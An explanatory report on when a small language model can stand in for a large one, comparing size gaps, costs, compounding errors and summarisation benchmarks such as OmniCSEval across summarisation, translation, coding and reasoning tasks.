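# Summarisation, translation, code and reasoning: which language-model tasks a smaller model can handle

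## What "easier" means when choosing between a small and a large model

Language models range in size from ones that run on a phone to ones that need a cluster of specialised chips. For choosing between a small and a large model, a task is easy in the relevant sense if the large model would do little better on it. A common rule of thumb says that summarising and translating are easy, so a small, cheap model will do, while writing code and reasoning through many steps are hard and call for a large one. That rule is a useful guide only if "easy" has this meaning, and people often use the word for something else.

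### Tokens, parameters and benchmarks

Tokens are small pieces of text, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *Pricing*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a rough rate of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token, so a 3,000-word report is about 4,000 tokens. Companies that sell access to a model mostly charge by the token, with one rate for input (everything the user sends) and a higher rate for output (everything the model writes).

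A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns input into output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, and these models are called "open-weight". According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, publishing the weights lets other people reuse, modify or adapt the model, and they can also run it on their own machines.

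A model with more parameters generally needs more memory and more computation for every token it writes, because it calculates each token from its parameters. According to the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, needs about 1,342 gigabytes of graphics memory, or two bytes per parameter, and therefore a cluster of eight top-end Nvidia chips. At the same two bytes, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes and fits on one of those chips. Many recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 39 models on German public-sector tasks, therefore estimated energy use from the active parameters, the total parameters and the number of tokens the model wrote.

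Prices also rise steeply with model size. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the company's small model costs $0.10 for a million tokens of input and $0.50 for a million of output, as long as the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its most capable public model at $8 and $40, eighty times as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much as its GPT-6 Luna. Summarising that 3,000-word report in 300 words would cost about $0.0006 with Haiku 5.5 and about $0.048 with Fable 5.2. The difference is negligible for one report, but for 100,000 reports the totals are $60 and $4,800.

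The cost also depends on whether the model runs in reasoning mode, where it writes out intermediate steps before its answer and so uses more tokens. The extra steps help a good deal with mathematics and code, but *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in tests on nine language pairs, models on average translated better without them.

There is no agreed definition of a small model. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) treats the term as purely relative, so a model with 8 billion parameters is large compared with one of 110 million and small compared with GPT-4. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a model small if it is open-weight with fewer than 15 billion parameters, or if it is the lightweight version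 in a commercial family. The rest of this report uses this second definition, except where a source defines the term differently.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions or at least an agreed way of scoring. HumanEval, for instance, consists of short descriptions of Python functions. The model writes each function, a program runs tests on it, and the score is the share of functions that pass. Summaries and translations have no such test, so researchers compare them with a human-written reference or have another language model, called an LLM judge, score them.

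### The common advice

The rule of thumb concerns four families of task. A typical request from each:

- Summarisation: "Sum up this support call in three sentences."
- Translation: "Put this message to a friend about getting pizza into German."
- Writing code: "Write a Python function that takes a list of dates and returns those that fall on a weekend."
- Multi-step reasoning: "Ana, Ben and Cleo must cover seven nights, Monday to Sunday. Ana never works two nights running, Ben is away at the weekend, and Cleo will do two nights at most. Who works when?"

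In the rota puzzle every assignment narrows the ones that remain, and a slip on Tuesday can spoil Sunday.

Thoughtworks regularly surveys and rates technologies. In April 2026 it rated small models "Assess" and described them as "competitive with older LLMs for tasks such as summarization and basic coding" (LLMs are large language models). By November 2026 it had moved them back up to "Trial", recommending them for summarisation, data extraction, sorting requests by intent and basic coding. It made an exception for agents (models that work in a loop and call software tools) when the job needs multi-step reasoning or dependable tool use.

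The developers say much the same about their own products. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model* assigns article summaries to the smallest of three models (Haiku), debugging to the middle one, and analysis of complex research papers to the largest. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* lists high-volume translation first among the uses of a model built for lightweight tasks, and also includes document summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* recommends the smallest GPT-5 model for summarisation and classification, while its *GPT-6 Astra* reserves the flagship for complex reasoning, coding and research.

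This advice deserves some weight because it comes from people who see a great many requests. But they are practitioners and sellers, and they rarely give scores for a small and a large model on the same summaries. The April comparison was also with *older* large models, and a small model can match last year's large model while still trailing this year's by a wide margin.

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends nearly the opposite, which is to start with the most capable model and move down only when speed or cost demands it. One reason is that when a small model fails, it is hard to know whether the model or the set-up around it is at fault. Another is that a capable model often needs fewer attempts and less thinking, so a finished task can cost less even though each token costs more. The company denies that its model classes specialise by type of work, and says that they differ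 mainly in "how hard a problem they can reliably carry". Anthropic charges far more for its large models, so its advice calls for some caution. But if its description is right, each of the four task families includes some work that a small model can handle and some that needs a large one.

### High scores, small gaps and steady answers

Calling a task "easy" can mean that every model scores well on it, that a small model does nearly as well as a large one, or that a model gets it right every time someone asks. People usually mean the first. The choice between a small and a large model depends on the size gap, which is the large model's score minus the small model's score on the same items.

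The two come apart readily. The figures below are invented, and stand for the share of outputs good enough to use.

| Task | Small model | Large model | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies to customer emails | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Naming the likely cause of a fault from a technician's notes | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

Drafting replies is easier than diagnosis in the ordinary sense, since both models do far better at it. It is also the task where the large model is worth its price. Over a thousand requests, the large model produces 150 more usable replies than the small one, but only 20 more usable diagnoses. If each request costs what the report summary did above, the large model adds about $47 to the bill for either task, or about 32 cents per extra usable reply and $2.37 per extra usable diagnosis. Someone following the rule of thumb would instead send the "easy" emails to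 the small model and the "hard" diagnoses to the large one.

The low scores on diagnosis matter when deciding whether to rely on a model alone. If 58% is too poor to use, 60% almost certainly is too, and the remedy is a human check, better notes or no model at all. Two points can still justify paying for the larger model where a single mistake is serious.

Real data show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations and measured completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary contains. GPT-5 and its smallest variant, GPT-5-nano, both did better on medical consultations (91.2% and 80.1%) than on everyday chat (81.8% and 75.7%), yet the gap between them was larger on the consultations, at 11 points against 6. On meetings, both models scored badly for conciseness, roughly the share of a summary's sentences that carry a key fact, and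 GPT-5 had no lead, with 63.6% against 64.1% for GPT-5-nano.

The gap between small and large models depends on which models are compared, so a general figure for "small models" can mislead. *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models* (2026) reports small models comparable to large ones on four of six tasks and far behind on the HumanEval coding test, where the best small model solved 12.8% of the problems and DeepSeek R1 solved 65.9%, a gap of 53 points. But the small models in that test had 150 million parameters or fewer, and the study counted Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion, as large. Mistral-7B scored 36.0%. It would be small by the 15-billion line, and the gap between it and DeepSeek R1 is 30 points, which is the more relevant figure for a buyer considering a 7-billion-parameter model. The particular model matters as much as its size class. Among the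 22 models that Dalerci and colleagues classed as small (20 billion parameters or fewer), some came close to the top in German summarisation and others came last.

Reliability is harder to see, because most benchmarks give a model one try at each item. Suppose two models both score 90%. The first always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the rest right, while the second fails at random, one time in ten, on any question. If each question is asked five times, the first model still gets 90% of the questions right on every try, but the second does so on about 59% (0.9⁵). If the test gave credit for one success in five tries, the second model would score almost 100%.

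*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on questions that are elementary for people, and gives credit only if a model answers correctly on repeated runs and on close variants of the question. Models from several developers still fail some of these questions.

Repetition can also widen a gap between small and large models that looks negligible. If a small model is right 90% of the time and a large one 97%, and both make errors at random, the gap on one try is 7 points. The chance of being right five times in a row is about 59% for the small model and 86% for the large one, a gap of 27 points. The larger gap matters more to anyone who runs the same kind of request thousands of times a day with nobody reading the output.

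### Easy and hard cases in one family

Summarisation can mean condensing a two-minute help-desk exchange or a film script. In the test set that Zhou and colleagues built, customer-service conversations averaged 266 tokens and two speakers, while screenplays averaged nearly 13,000 tokens and 19 speakers. GPT-5 captured 91.1% of the key facts in the customer-service conversations and GPT-5-nano captured 87.4%, a gap that few businesses would pay to close. On screenplays, GPT-5 captured 75.1% and GPT-5-nano 34.5%, a gap more than ten times as wide, although the instruction to summarise the conversation was the same.

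Coding tasks vary at least as much in difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* recommends the smallest model in that family for simpler supporting tasks in coding, such as those a larger model might hand off. At the other end, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the software tasks in the benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, so even the most capable public models fail about half the time. Translation may involve a pizza invitation or a patent claim, and a reasoning problem may take two steps or forty.

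Some systems already sort requests by difficulty instead of by type of task. Google publishes sample instructions for a router, a component that picks a model for each request before any model answers it. Under these instructions, a request is complex if it would take roughly four or more steps, is highly ambiguous or large in scope, or calls for strategic planning or tracing a bug to its root cause. Specific, bounded requests, including coding requests, go to the cheaper model.

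## Features of a task that predict the size gap

Six features of a request help predict how much better a large model would do on it than a small one: where the needed information comes from, how rare that information or the language is, how much text the model must consider at once, how many different outputs would be acceptable, how many steps depend on earlier ones, and whether the output is easy to check. All six can be judged before either model runs, and they are often a better guide than the task family. *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two requests for a website that look alike, although one needs only a simple personal page and the other needs complex functions and planning.

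There is good evidence that ratings of this kind can forecast success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, to rate how much a question demands of one ability, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models on the same questions. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the ratings predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The predictions were less accurate for small models. The method also forecasts one model's success at a time, so estimating a size gap requires forecasting the large and small models separately and subtracting one result from the other.

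A forecast gap is also an average across problems, so the better model overall may not be better on each one. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on 3,136 mathematics and science problems, and in every pair each model solved some that the other missed.

### Information, rarity, length and acceptable outputs

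The size gap depends partly on whether the prompt contains the answer. To answer "What notice must the tenant give under the lease below?", a model only has to find the clause and restate it. To answer "What notice must a tenant give in Portugal?", it has to use knowledge stored in its parameters, and a model with fewer parameters stores less. In tests by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, a model's scores on knowledge depended mostly on its size. Scores on mathematics and logic were clearly higher in models that write out intermediate steps, even in 7-billion-parameter models that had learned to do so from a larger one. This fits the hypothesis that reasoning compresses into few parameters while knowledge does not.

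A shortage of parameters matters more when a task depends on material that is rare in the training text. Faroese is much rarer there than Spanish, for example, so a small model should have more trouble translating a warranty card into Faroese. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mix, the model learned essentially none of them, although each fact appeared thousands of times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that the model has limited capacity and uses it on the more common material. They also found a similar threshold in model size.

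Large models can also fail on rare material, and the gap then closes because small models fail too. *Playing Psychic* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller QwQ-32B on translating code between programming languages. Even DeepSeek-R1 did much worse when translating into Fortran, which is scarce in training data.

The size gap seems to widen when a task requires a model to use a lot of text at once, such as finding contradictory deadlines across forty emails rather than checking one email for a deadline. To write each token, a model weighs the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that slight errors in this weighing add up over the length of the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on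 eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. Pro did markedly better than the other two on all of them. These tasks are artificial, but the gap was also wide on the screenplays in the previous section.

An error matters more when a task has few acceptable outputs. Hundreds of titles would suit a given talk, so a small model's first suggestion may well be acceptable, but an invoice has only one correct total. Multiple-choice questions narrow the measured gap, because guessing raises the weaker model's score more. Suppose a small model can solve 40% of a set of questions and a large one 80%. If each question has four options and the models guess at random on those they can't solve, they score 55% and 85%, so a true gap of 40 points shows up as 30. The gap on open questions is therefore likely to be wider than a multiple-choice benchmark shows.

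### Dependent steps

Converting fifty prices from dollars to euros and running a loan forward fifty months, applying each month's rate and payment, both involve fifty small calculations. But each loan balance depends on the one before it, so a mistake in the third month makes every later balance wrong, while a mistake in the price list affects only one line.

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and the result is right only when every step is right, the probability of a right result is pⁿ. The table gives this probability for a model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 95%.

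| Dependent steps | 99% per step | 95% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 18 points |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 53 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0% | under 1 point |

A 4-point difference in success rate per step grows to 53 points over fifty steps. The gap is widest, at 54 points, around forty steps. It then shrinks because the better model also starts to fail, and at 500 steps there is little reason to pay for that model unless someone first breaks the job into pieces.

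*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that a model with an error rate of ε per step has at most an e^(−εn) chance of succeeding over n steps. This bound falls to about 37% when n reaches 1/ε, which is 100 steps for a model that errs on 1% of steps and 20 steps for one that errs on 5%.

### Checking and recovery

The calculation so far treats every error as final. In practice a program, a person or the model itself may notice a mistake and put it right. Suppose that happens to a share r of errors before the next step begins. A step now leaves an error behind only if it goes wrong, with probability 1 − p, and the error also escapes notice, with probability 1 − r. The effective success rate per step is therefore

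1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If an outside check catches 90% of the errors made by each of the two models above, their per-step accuracy rises to 99.9% and 99.5%. Over fifty steps, they then finish correctly 95% and 78% of the time, and the gap between them falls from 53 points to 17. If each model has to find its own mistakes instead, and the better one catches 80% of them while the weaker one catches half, they finish correctly 90% and 28% of the time. The gap is then 62 points, wider than with no checking.

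Whether a task's output can be checked easily and automatically also helps predict the size gap. For example, anyone can test a database query that lists customers with no orders in 2025 by running it on a small table whose answer they know. Advice on whether a customer should move her pension has no such test, and a small model's poor advice may read as well as a large model's good advice.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared Tmax-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, with GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. The comparison used 100 terminal tasks, which are jobs such as configuring a server or repairing a code project by typing commands. On one try, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time and Tmax-9B 55.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. When each model had 32 tries and a task counted as solved if any try passed its tests, GLM-5.2 solved 92.0% and Tmax-9B 84.0%, a gap of 8.0 points.

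In those results, tests were used to select the successful attempts. When each model instead had to choose the most promising of 32 attempts, all made by Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-5.2 chose a successful one for 64.6% of tasks and Tmax-9B for 55.4%, compared with 42.0% for a random choice. The small models could often produce a right answer but not recognise it. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

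All three small models also overestimated their chances of success when asked before starting a task, GLM-5.2 by 13 percentage points on average, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Examining the task is therefore a better way to judge whether a small model can do it than asking the model.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula pⁿ assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that errors are independent from one step to the next. Neither assumption holds very well for language models.

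*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that if every token carried a 1% risk of error, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time, yet models routinely write coherent answers many pages long. Its explanation is that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. In a 1,000-token answer with a 1% risk at every token, the chance of no error is about one in 23,000. If only 20 of the tokens carry that risk, and the other 980 each carry a risk of one in 100,000, the chance is 81%. The n in the formula should therefore count only the decisions that could make the answer wrong, such as which method to use or which clause applies, and leave out the routine words between them.

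Errors also come in groups. Raju and Netrapalli found that the independent-error formula fits their data badly. Their own formula keeps accuracy close to 100% up to a certain length, after which it drops, and at great lengths it falls more slowly than pⁿ. This formula fit the results well on most of the eight tasks but failed completely on one. If they are right, a small model may look perfect on short examples and fail on ones only moderately longer, so testing only on short examples can badly understate the gap.

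A model's repeated tries at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. *Bank-World* (2026) tested four models on 25 banking tasks, eight times each. For one model, listed as Sol, two tries at the same task both succeeded 44% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, this would imply a 66% chance of success per try and a 4% chance of eight successes in a row. Sol passed 8 of the 25 tasks (32%) on all eight tries and failed 5 every time. Retrying therefore helps only with tasks a model sometimes gets right.

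I would not use pⁿ to forecast a pass rate, then, 

but it does show which way the gap moves as the chain of decisions gets longer.

### Why chains of steps go wrong

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a standard optimisation problem. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of solutions from training instead of applying a general method, and that early errors carried into later steps. Those models had no reasoning mode, and current ones are far ahead of them. The paper's advice to use language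 models where a task takes few steps or scoring can be lenient has held up better than its results.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes made their first wrong move earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. It attributed this to fundamental limits in how models apply a procedure. Raju and Netrapalli answer that an accumulation of small errors can explain much of the failure on long tasks without any collapse of reasoning, and that models can easily write code to solve such problems. If accumulated error is the cause, a more precise model gets further before it fails, and the size gap on long tasks is wide. If models lack the method altogether, a larger model may fail just as badly as a smaller one.

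Studies from 2026 find that even strong models often handle the parts of a problem and fail to put them together:

- *Composition Collapse* (2026) examined questions that combine facts a model gets right when asked for each alone. Of 251 apparent failures, 181 were real failures to combine, and in nearly half of those the model put events in the wrong order. The other 70 were mostly formatting or scoring problems, a reminder to read the failures before counting them.
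- *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) tested leading models on logic questions. Among the failures it analysed, 89.9% involved combining the steps and 21.1% involved misunderstanding the logic (some involved both). Many answers stopped after one or two correct options, although the model's own working had identified more.
- *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) looked at scientific questions that draw on several documents. Even when the models had retrieved every document they needed, failures to combine the evidence averaged 58.6% across errors. Putting the information in the prompt removes the need to remember it, and the work of joining it up remains.

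He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one version of small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and another on chains of operations. Training on single operations helped little with chains, while training on chains improved both. Chains were harder when they were longer, switched between kinds of operation, or merged results from separate branches, and merging caused the most difficulty. On a task with branches, the 4-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect at the single operations, but after training on those alone, its accuracy on the whole task still fell quickly to almost zero as the problems grew. A small model should therefore be tested on the whole job, since success on each part is weak evidence about the whole.

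On terminal tasks, Suvarna and colleagues found that small and large models had the same main faults, but small models more often repeated steps, ignored the specification and checked their work poorly. In *DecompSR* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning over many steps, small models made more errors of form and large ones more errors of meaning. That result is mildly encouraging for the use of small models, because a program can often catch a malformed answer but rarely catches a well-formed wrong one.

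### All-or-nothing scoring

A benchmark's scoring rule can turn a modest difference between models into a wide gap. Suppose a small model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80% of the time and a large one 95%. Scored digit by digit, they are 15 points apart. If only a fully correct number earns credit, and errors are again assumed to be independent, they score 33% and 77%, a gap of about 45 points. This is the same pⁿ calculation as before, with n counting digits instead of steps.

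In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. An often-cited case of sudden improvement was three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on similar arithmetic tasks, giving partial credit for each correct token, the jumps became steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on a large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Their argument assumes that a model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, which they admit is false but use as an approximation.

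Later work supports part of this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used smoother scores, such as the probability a model gives to the right option, and still found sudden improvement once training had gone far enough. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can also mislead. For example, if the right sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. They also report a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, which found no sharp jump with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Some jumps are probably real, and scoring exaggerates many others.

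The right score for choosing a model depends on the use. A payment system needs the whole invoice total, so the 45-point gap is the relevant one. A manager who wants the action items from a meeting can use a list with four of the five, so partial credit is a better measure for her.

### The checklist on four requests

The table applies the six features to one request from each family. Three come from the previous section: the pizza message to be translated into German, the Python function that picks out weekend dates, and the rota for Ana, Ben and Cleo. For summarisation, the table uses a harder request: "Summarise this 80-page case file in date order, and flag any statements that conflict."

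| Feature | Case file | Pizza message | Weekend function | Rota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | The prompt | The model's German | The model's Python | The prompt |
| Rare knowledge or language | No | No | No | No |
| Text to hold together | About 50,000 tokens | One message | One sentence | A few rules |
| Acceptable outputs | Many wordings, one set of facts | Several | Any function that works | Several rotas |
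| Dependent steps | Dozens | Almost none | Two or three | About seven |
| Cheap check | No | Only by a German reader | Yes, run it on known dates | Yes, test each rule |
| Likely size gap | Wide | Narrow | Narrow | Moderate on one try, narrower with retries |

The case for a large model is strongest for the summary, even though summarisation is supposedly an easy family. The task is long, its steps depend on each other, and there is no quick way to check the result. These features make each other worse. A misread date on page 12 can hide a conflict on page 70, and nobody will notice without reading the file. The rota comes from a supposedly hard family, but a few lines of code can reject any rota that breaks a rule and prompt the small model for another.

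A small change to a request can change whether a smaller model can handle it. With Faroese in place of German, translating the pizza message takes rare knowledge, and few people nearby could check the result. If the weekend function has to fit into a large program with its own calendar rules, the model must keep track of far more text, and a test on a few known dates may miss a mistake.

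## Summarisation: short texts, long texts and invented facts

Tests of summaries support giving the 80-page case file to a large model, mostly because small models leave out more. This gap grows with the length of the text. Apart from the very smallest, small models invent only slightly more facts than large ones do.

### How researchers score a summary

Suppose a call to a help desk contains five key facts: the customer's router has stopped working, she has already restarted it, the company will send a new one, it will arrive on Thursday, and she must return the old one within 14 days. A model summarises the call as: "The customer's router has stopped working. The company will send a new one, which will arrive on Friday. The agent was polite."

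This summary contains two of the five key facts (the arrival day is wrong), so its completeness is 40%. Two of its three sentences contain a key fact, so its conciseness is 67%. For faithfulness, the scorer breaks the summary into single statements and counts those that the source supports. If the agent was polite, the call supports three of the four statements, so the summary's faithfulness is 75%.

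If the model had written only the first sentence, it would have scored 100% for faithfulness, 100% for conciseness and 20% for completeness. A model can look trustworthy by writing little, so a claim that a small model "rarely makes things up" is hard to interpret without a completeness score. The scores also weight every key fact equally, although omitting the 14-day deadline would harm the customer more than omitting the restart.

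A summary's completeness score also depends on how finely the scorer divides the source into facts. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted about 22 claims per article, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model extracted about 14 from the same articles. The same summary can therefore score higher against the shorter list. The ranking of the summarising models stayed stable whichever model extracted the claims, so scores can be compared within a study but not between studies.

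### A test on 1,800 conversations

OmniCSEval, a conversation test by Zhou and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of small and large models on these three scores. It takes conversations of 128 to about 32,000 tokens from 13 existing datasets, with 300 for each of six settings: everyday chat, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, medical consultations and meetings. Thirteen large and 15 small models wrote 50,400 summaries in total, all from the same bare instruction to summarise the conversation.

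To make the answer key, Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts of each conversation, then reviewed its list and removed the facts it judged inessential. The remaining facts went straight into the key. Four of the researchers, working in two groups, examined the 4,759 removed facts and restored 1,659 on which the reviewers agreed. The final key holds 27,631 facts, about 15 per conversation, so people reviewed only 6% of them. The procedure had no step for finding facts that Gemini had missed, so "completeness" here means something close to agreement with a strong model about what matters.

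DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the summaries. It split them into 1.1 million statements, checked each statement against the conversation, and checked each key fact against the summary. None of the models used for scoring was among the 28 tested. To check the judge, six graduate students marked 120 of the summaries by hand. The judge matched them closely on whether a summary contained a given key fact, with a macro F1 score (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.958. It did less well on whether the conversation supported a statement, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported statements) of 0.871. The students also agreed less among themselves on that question. The faithfulness scores are therefore less reliable. All 28 models score between 91.0% and 96.4% on faithfulness, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. However, two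 other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order.

Averaging the published scores within each group of models gives this picture:

| Group | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, reasoning mode (7 models) | 70.6% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| Small, reasoning mode (7) | 60.8% | 81.5% | 93.9% |
| Large, no reasoning mode (6) | 58.8% | 77.3% | 95.5% |
| Small, no reasoning mode (8) | 51.4% | 74.7% | 94.6% |

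The size gap in completeness is 10 points with reasoning mode and 7 without it. In faithfulness it is about a point either way.

Comparing individual models shows the same pattern more clearly. GPT-4o-mini nearly matches GPT-5 in faithfulness (96.1% against 96.4%) but trails it by 32 points in completeness (49.7% against 81.7%). Size explains only part of that gap, because GPT-4o-mini is also older and has no reasoning mode. GPT-4o, its full-size counterpart, scores 59.6% in completeness.

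Paying for a larger model doesn't always produce better summaries. On average, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini tied on completeness (60.1% and 60.2%), and the smaller model was slightly ahead on the other two scores. But GPT-4.1 kept more of the key facts in screenplays (44.6% against 36.4%), while GPT-4.1-mini led on meetings, interviews, customer service and everyday chat. The even smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored only 42.6% overall, so a tie between a large model and its "mini" version doesn't mean the "nano" version will do as well.

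With GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the gap follows the length of the conversation:

| Setting | Average length | GPT-5 completeness | GPT-5-mini completeness | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 215 tokens | 81.8% | 81.4% | 0.4 points |
| Customer service | 266 | 91.1% | 91.5% | −0.4 |
| Medical consultation | 1,074 | 91.2% | 85.8% | 5.4 |
| Media interview | 1,683 | 70.1% | 63.7% | 6.4 |
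| Meeting | 10,261 | 80.7% | 67.9% | 12.8 |
| Screenplay | 12,868 | 75.1% | 51.8% | 23.3 |

A meeting in this test has about 20 key facts. GPT-5 kept 16 of them on average, GPT-5-mini 13 and GPT-4o-mini five. The difficulty seems to be picking the facts out of a long text, rather than how many there are. Medical consultations contain more key facts than screenplays (21 against 18) in a twelfth of the length, and GPT-5-mini kept 86% of them. Open-weight models' scores drop sooner as texts get longer. Qwen3-14B, in reasoning mode, trailed GPT-5 by 5 points on everyday chat, 10 on customer service and nearly 40 on screenplays.

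These gaps could be narrower for a buyer, for two reasons. The instruction didn't indicate length or purpose, so a model that tends to write short summaries left more out, and it might include more if the user asked for every decision and deadline. The newest model in the test also dates from November 2025, and small models have improved since, though large ones have too.

### Why reasoning mode helps with one score and not the other

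The clearest evidence comes from models that can run with reasoning mode on or off. Switching it on raised completeness from 55.2% to 60.0% for Qwen3-14B, from 50.9% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.3% to 61.7% for the much larger GLM-4.6. Faithfulness fell by 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.3 for Qwen3-8B, and did not change for GLM-4.6. Conciseness rose in all three, so the models were not simply writing more.

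One likely reason is that the scores measure different kinds of work. To write a complete summary, a model has to decide which 20 facts in a 600-sentence meeting matter, and intermediate steps let it list and compare candidates before it starts writing. Results from two DeepSeek models fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1, which has a reasoning mode, kept 53.9% of the key facts in meetings, against 34.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has none. On everyday chat, R1 led by only 4 points.

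A faithful summary needs little planning, because each sentence only has to match its own passage. The intermediate steps may even do harm, because the model ends up summarising partly from its own notes. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models answering questions from a supplied text strayed from it more in their intermediate steps than in their final answers. It is a guess that the same drift explains the summaries, since none of these studies tested it directly.

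Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared GPT-4.1, prompted in eight ways to work in steps, with three models that reason internally (o1, o3 and GPT-5), on eight datasets ranging from chat messages to scientific papers. GPT-5 had the best scores for factual consistency, with its clearest lead on long texts. This seems at odds with the on-off comparisons above, but those isolate the reasoning mode better, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in much besides its reasoning. Prompting GPT-4.1 to work in steps does isolate reasoning, and it made the summaries more like the human-written ones but often less faithful. Yuan and Zhang also found that a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve summaries and could make them less consistent with the source. In OmniCSEval, GPT-5-nano used the most reasoning tokens of any model but ranked in the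 middle or lower for conciseness and faithfulness.

For a buyer, the mode is worth its extra tokens on long meetings and probably not on two-minute chats.

### News, law and medical records

News articles are the texts that small models summarise best. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to summarise 2,000 articles of 500 to 1,500 tokens in two sentences each. The best, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 3B, did as well as models with about 70 billion parameters. More detailed prompts helped little and sometimes made the summaries worse.

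This result is weaker than it sounds because a two-sentence summary can't be complete, so the task doesn't test completeness, which small models do badly. The main score measured similarity to summaries by two older large models, which is a poor way to detect wrong facts. For example, one article reported a football match in which Phil Foden scored two goals, one of them the equaliser, before Erling Haaland scored in stoppage time. A model with half a billion parameters wrote that Foden scored twice in the last minute. Its summary still scored 66.6, compared with 70.1 for a better one by Llama 3.2 3B.

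Even the large models of 2026 have trouble with longer and denser documents. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 with human summary writers on five datasets, including news, science and EU law in 24 languages. In blind comparisons, raters ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored higher for information and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. The models followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers and compressed it less.

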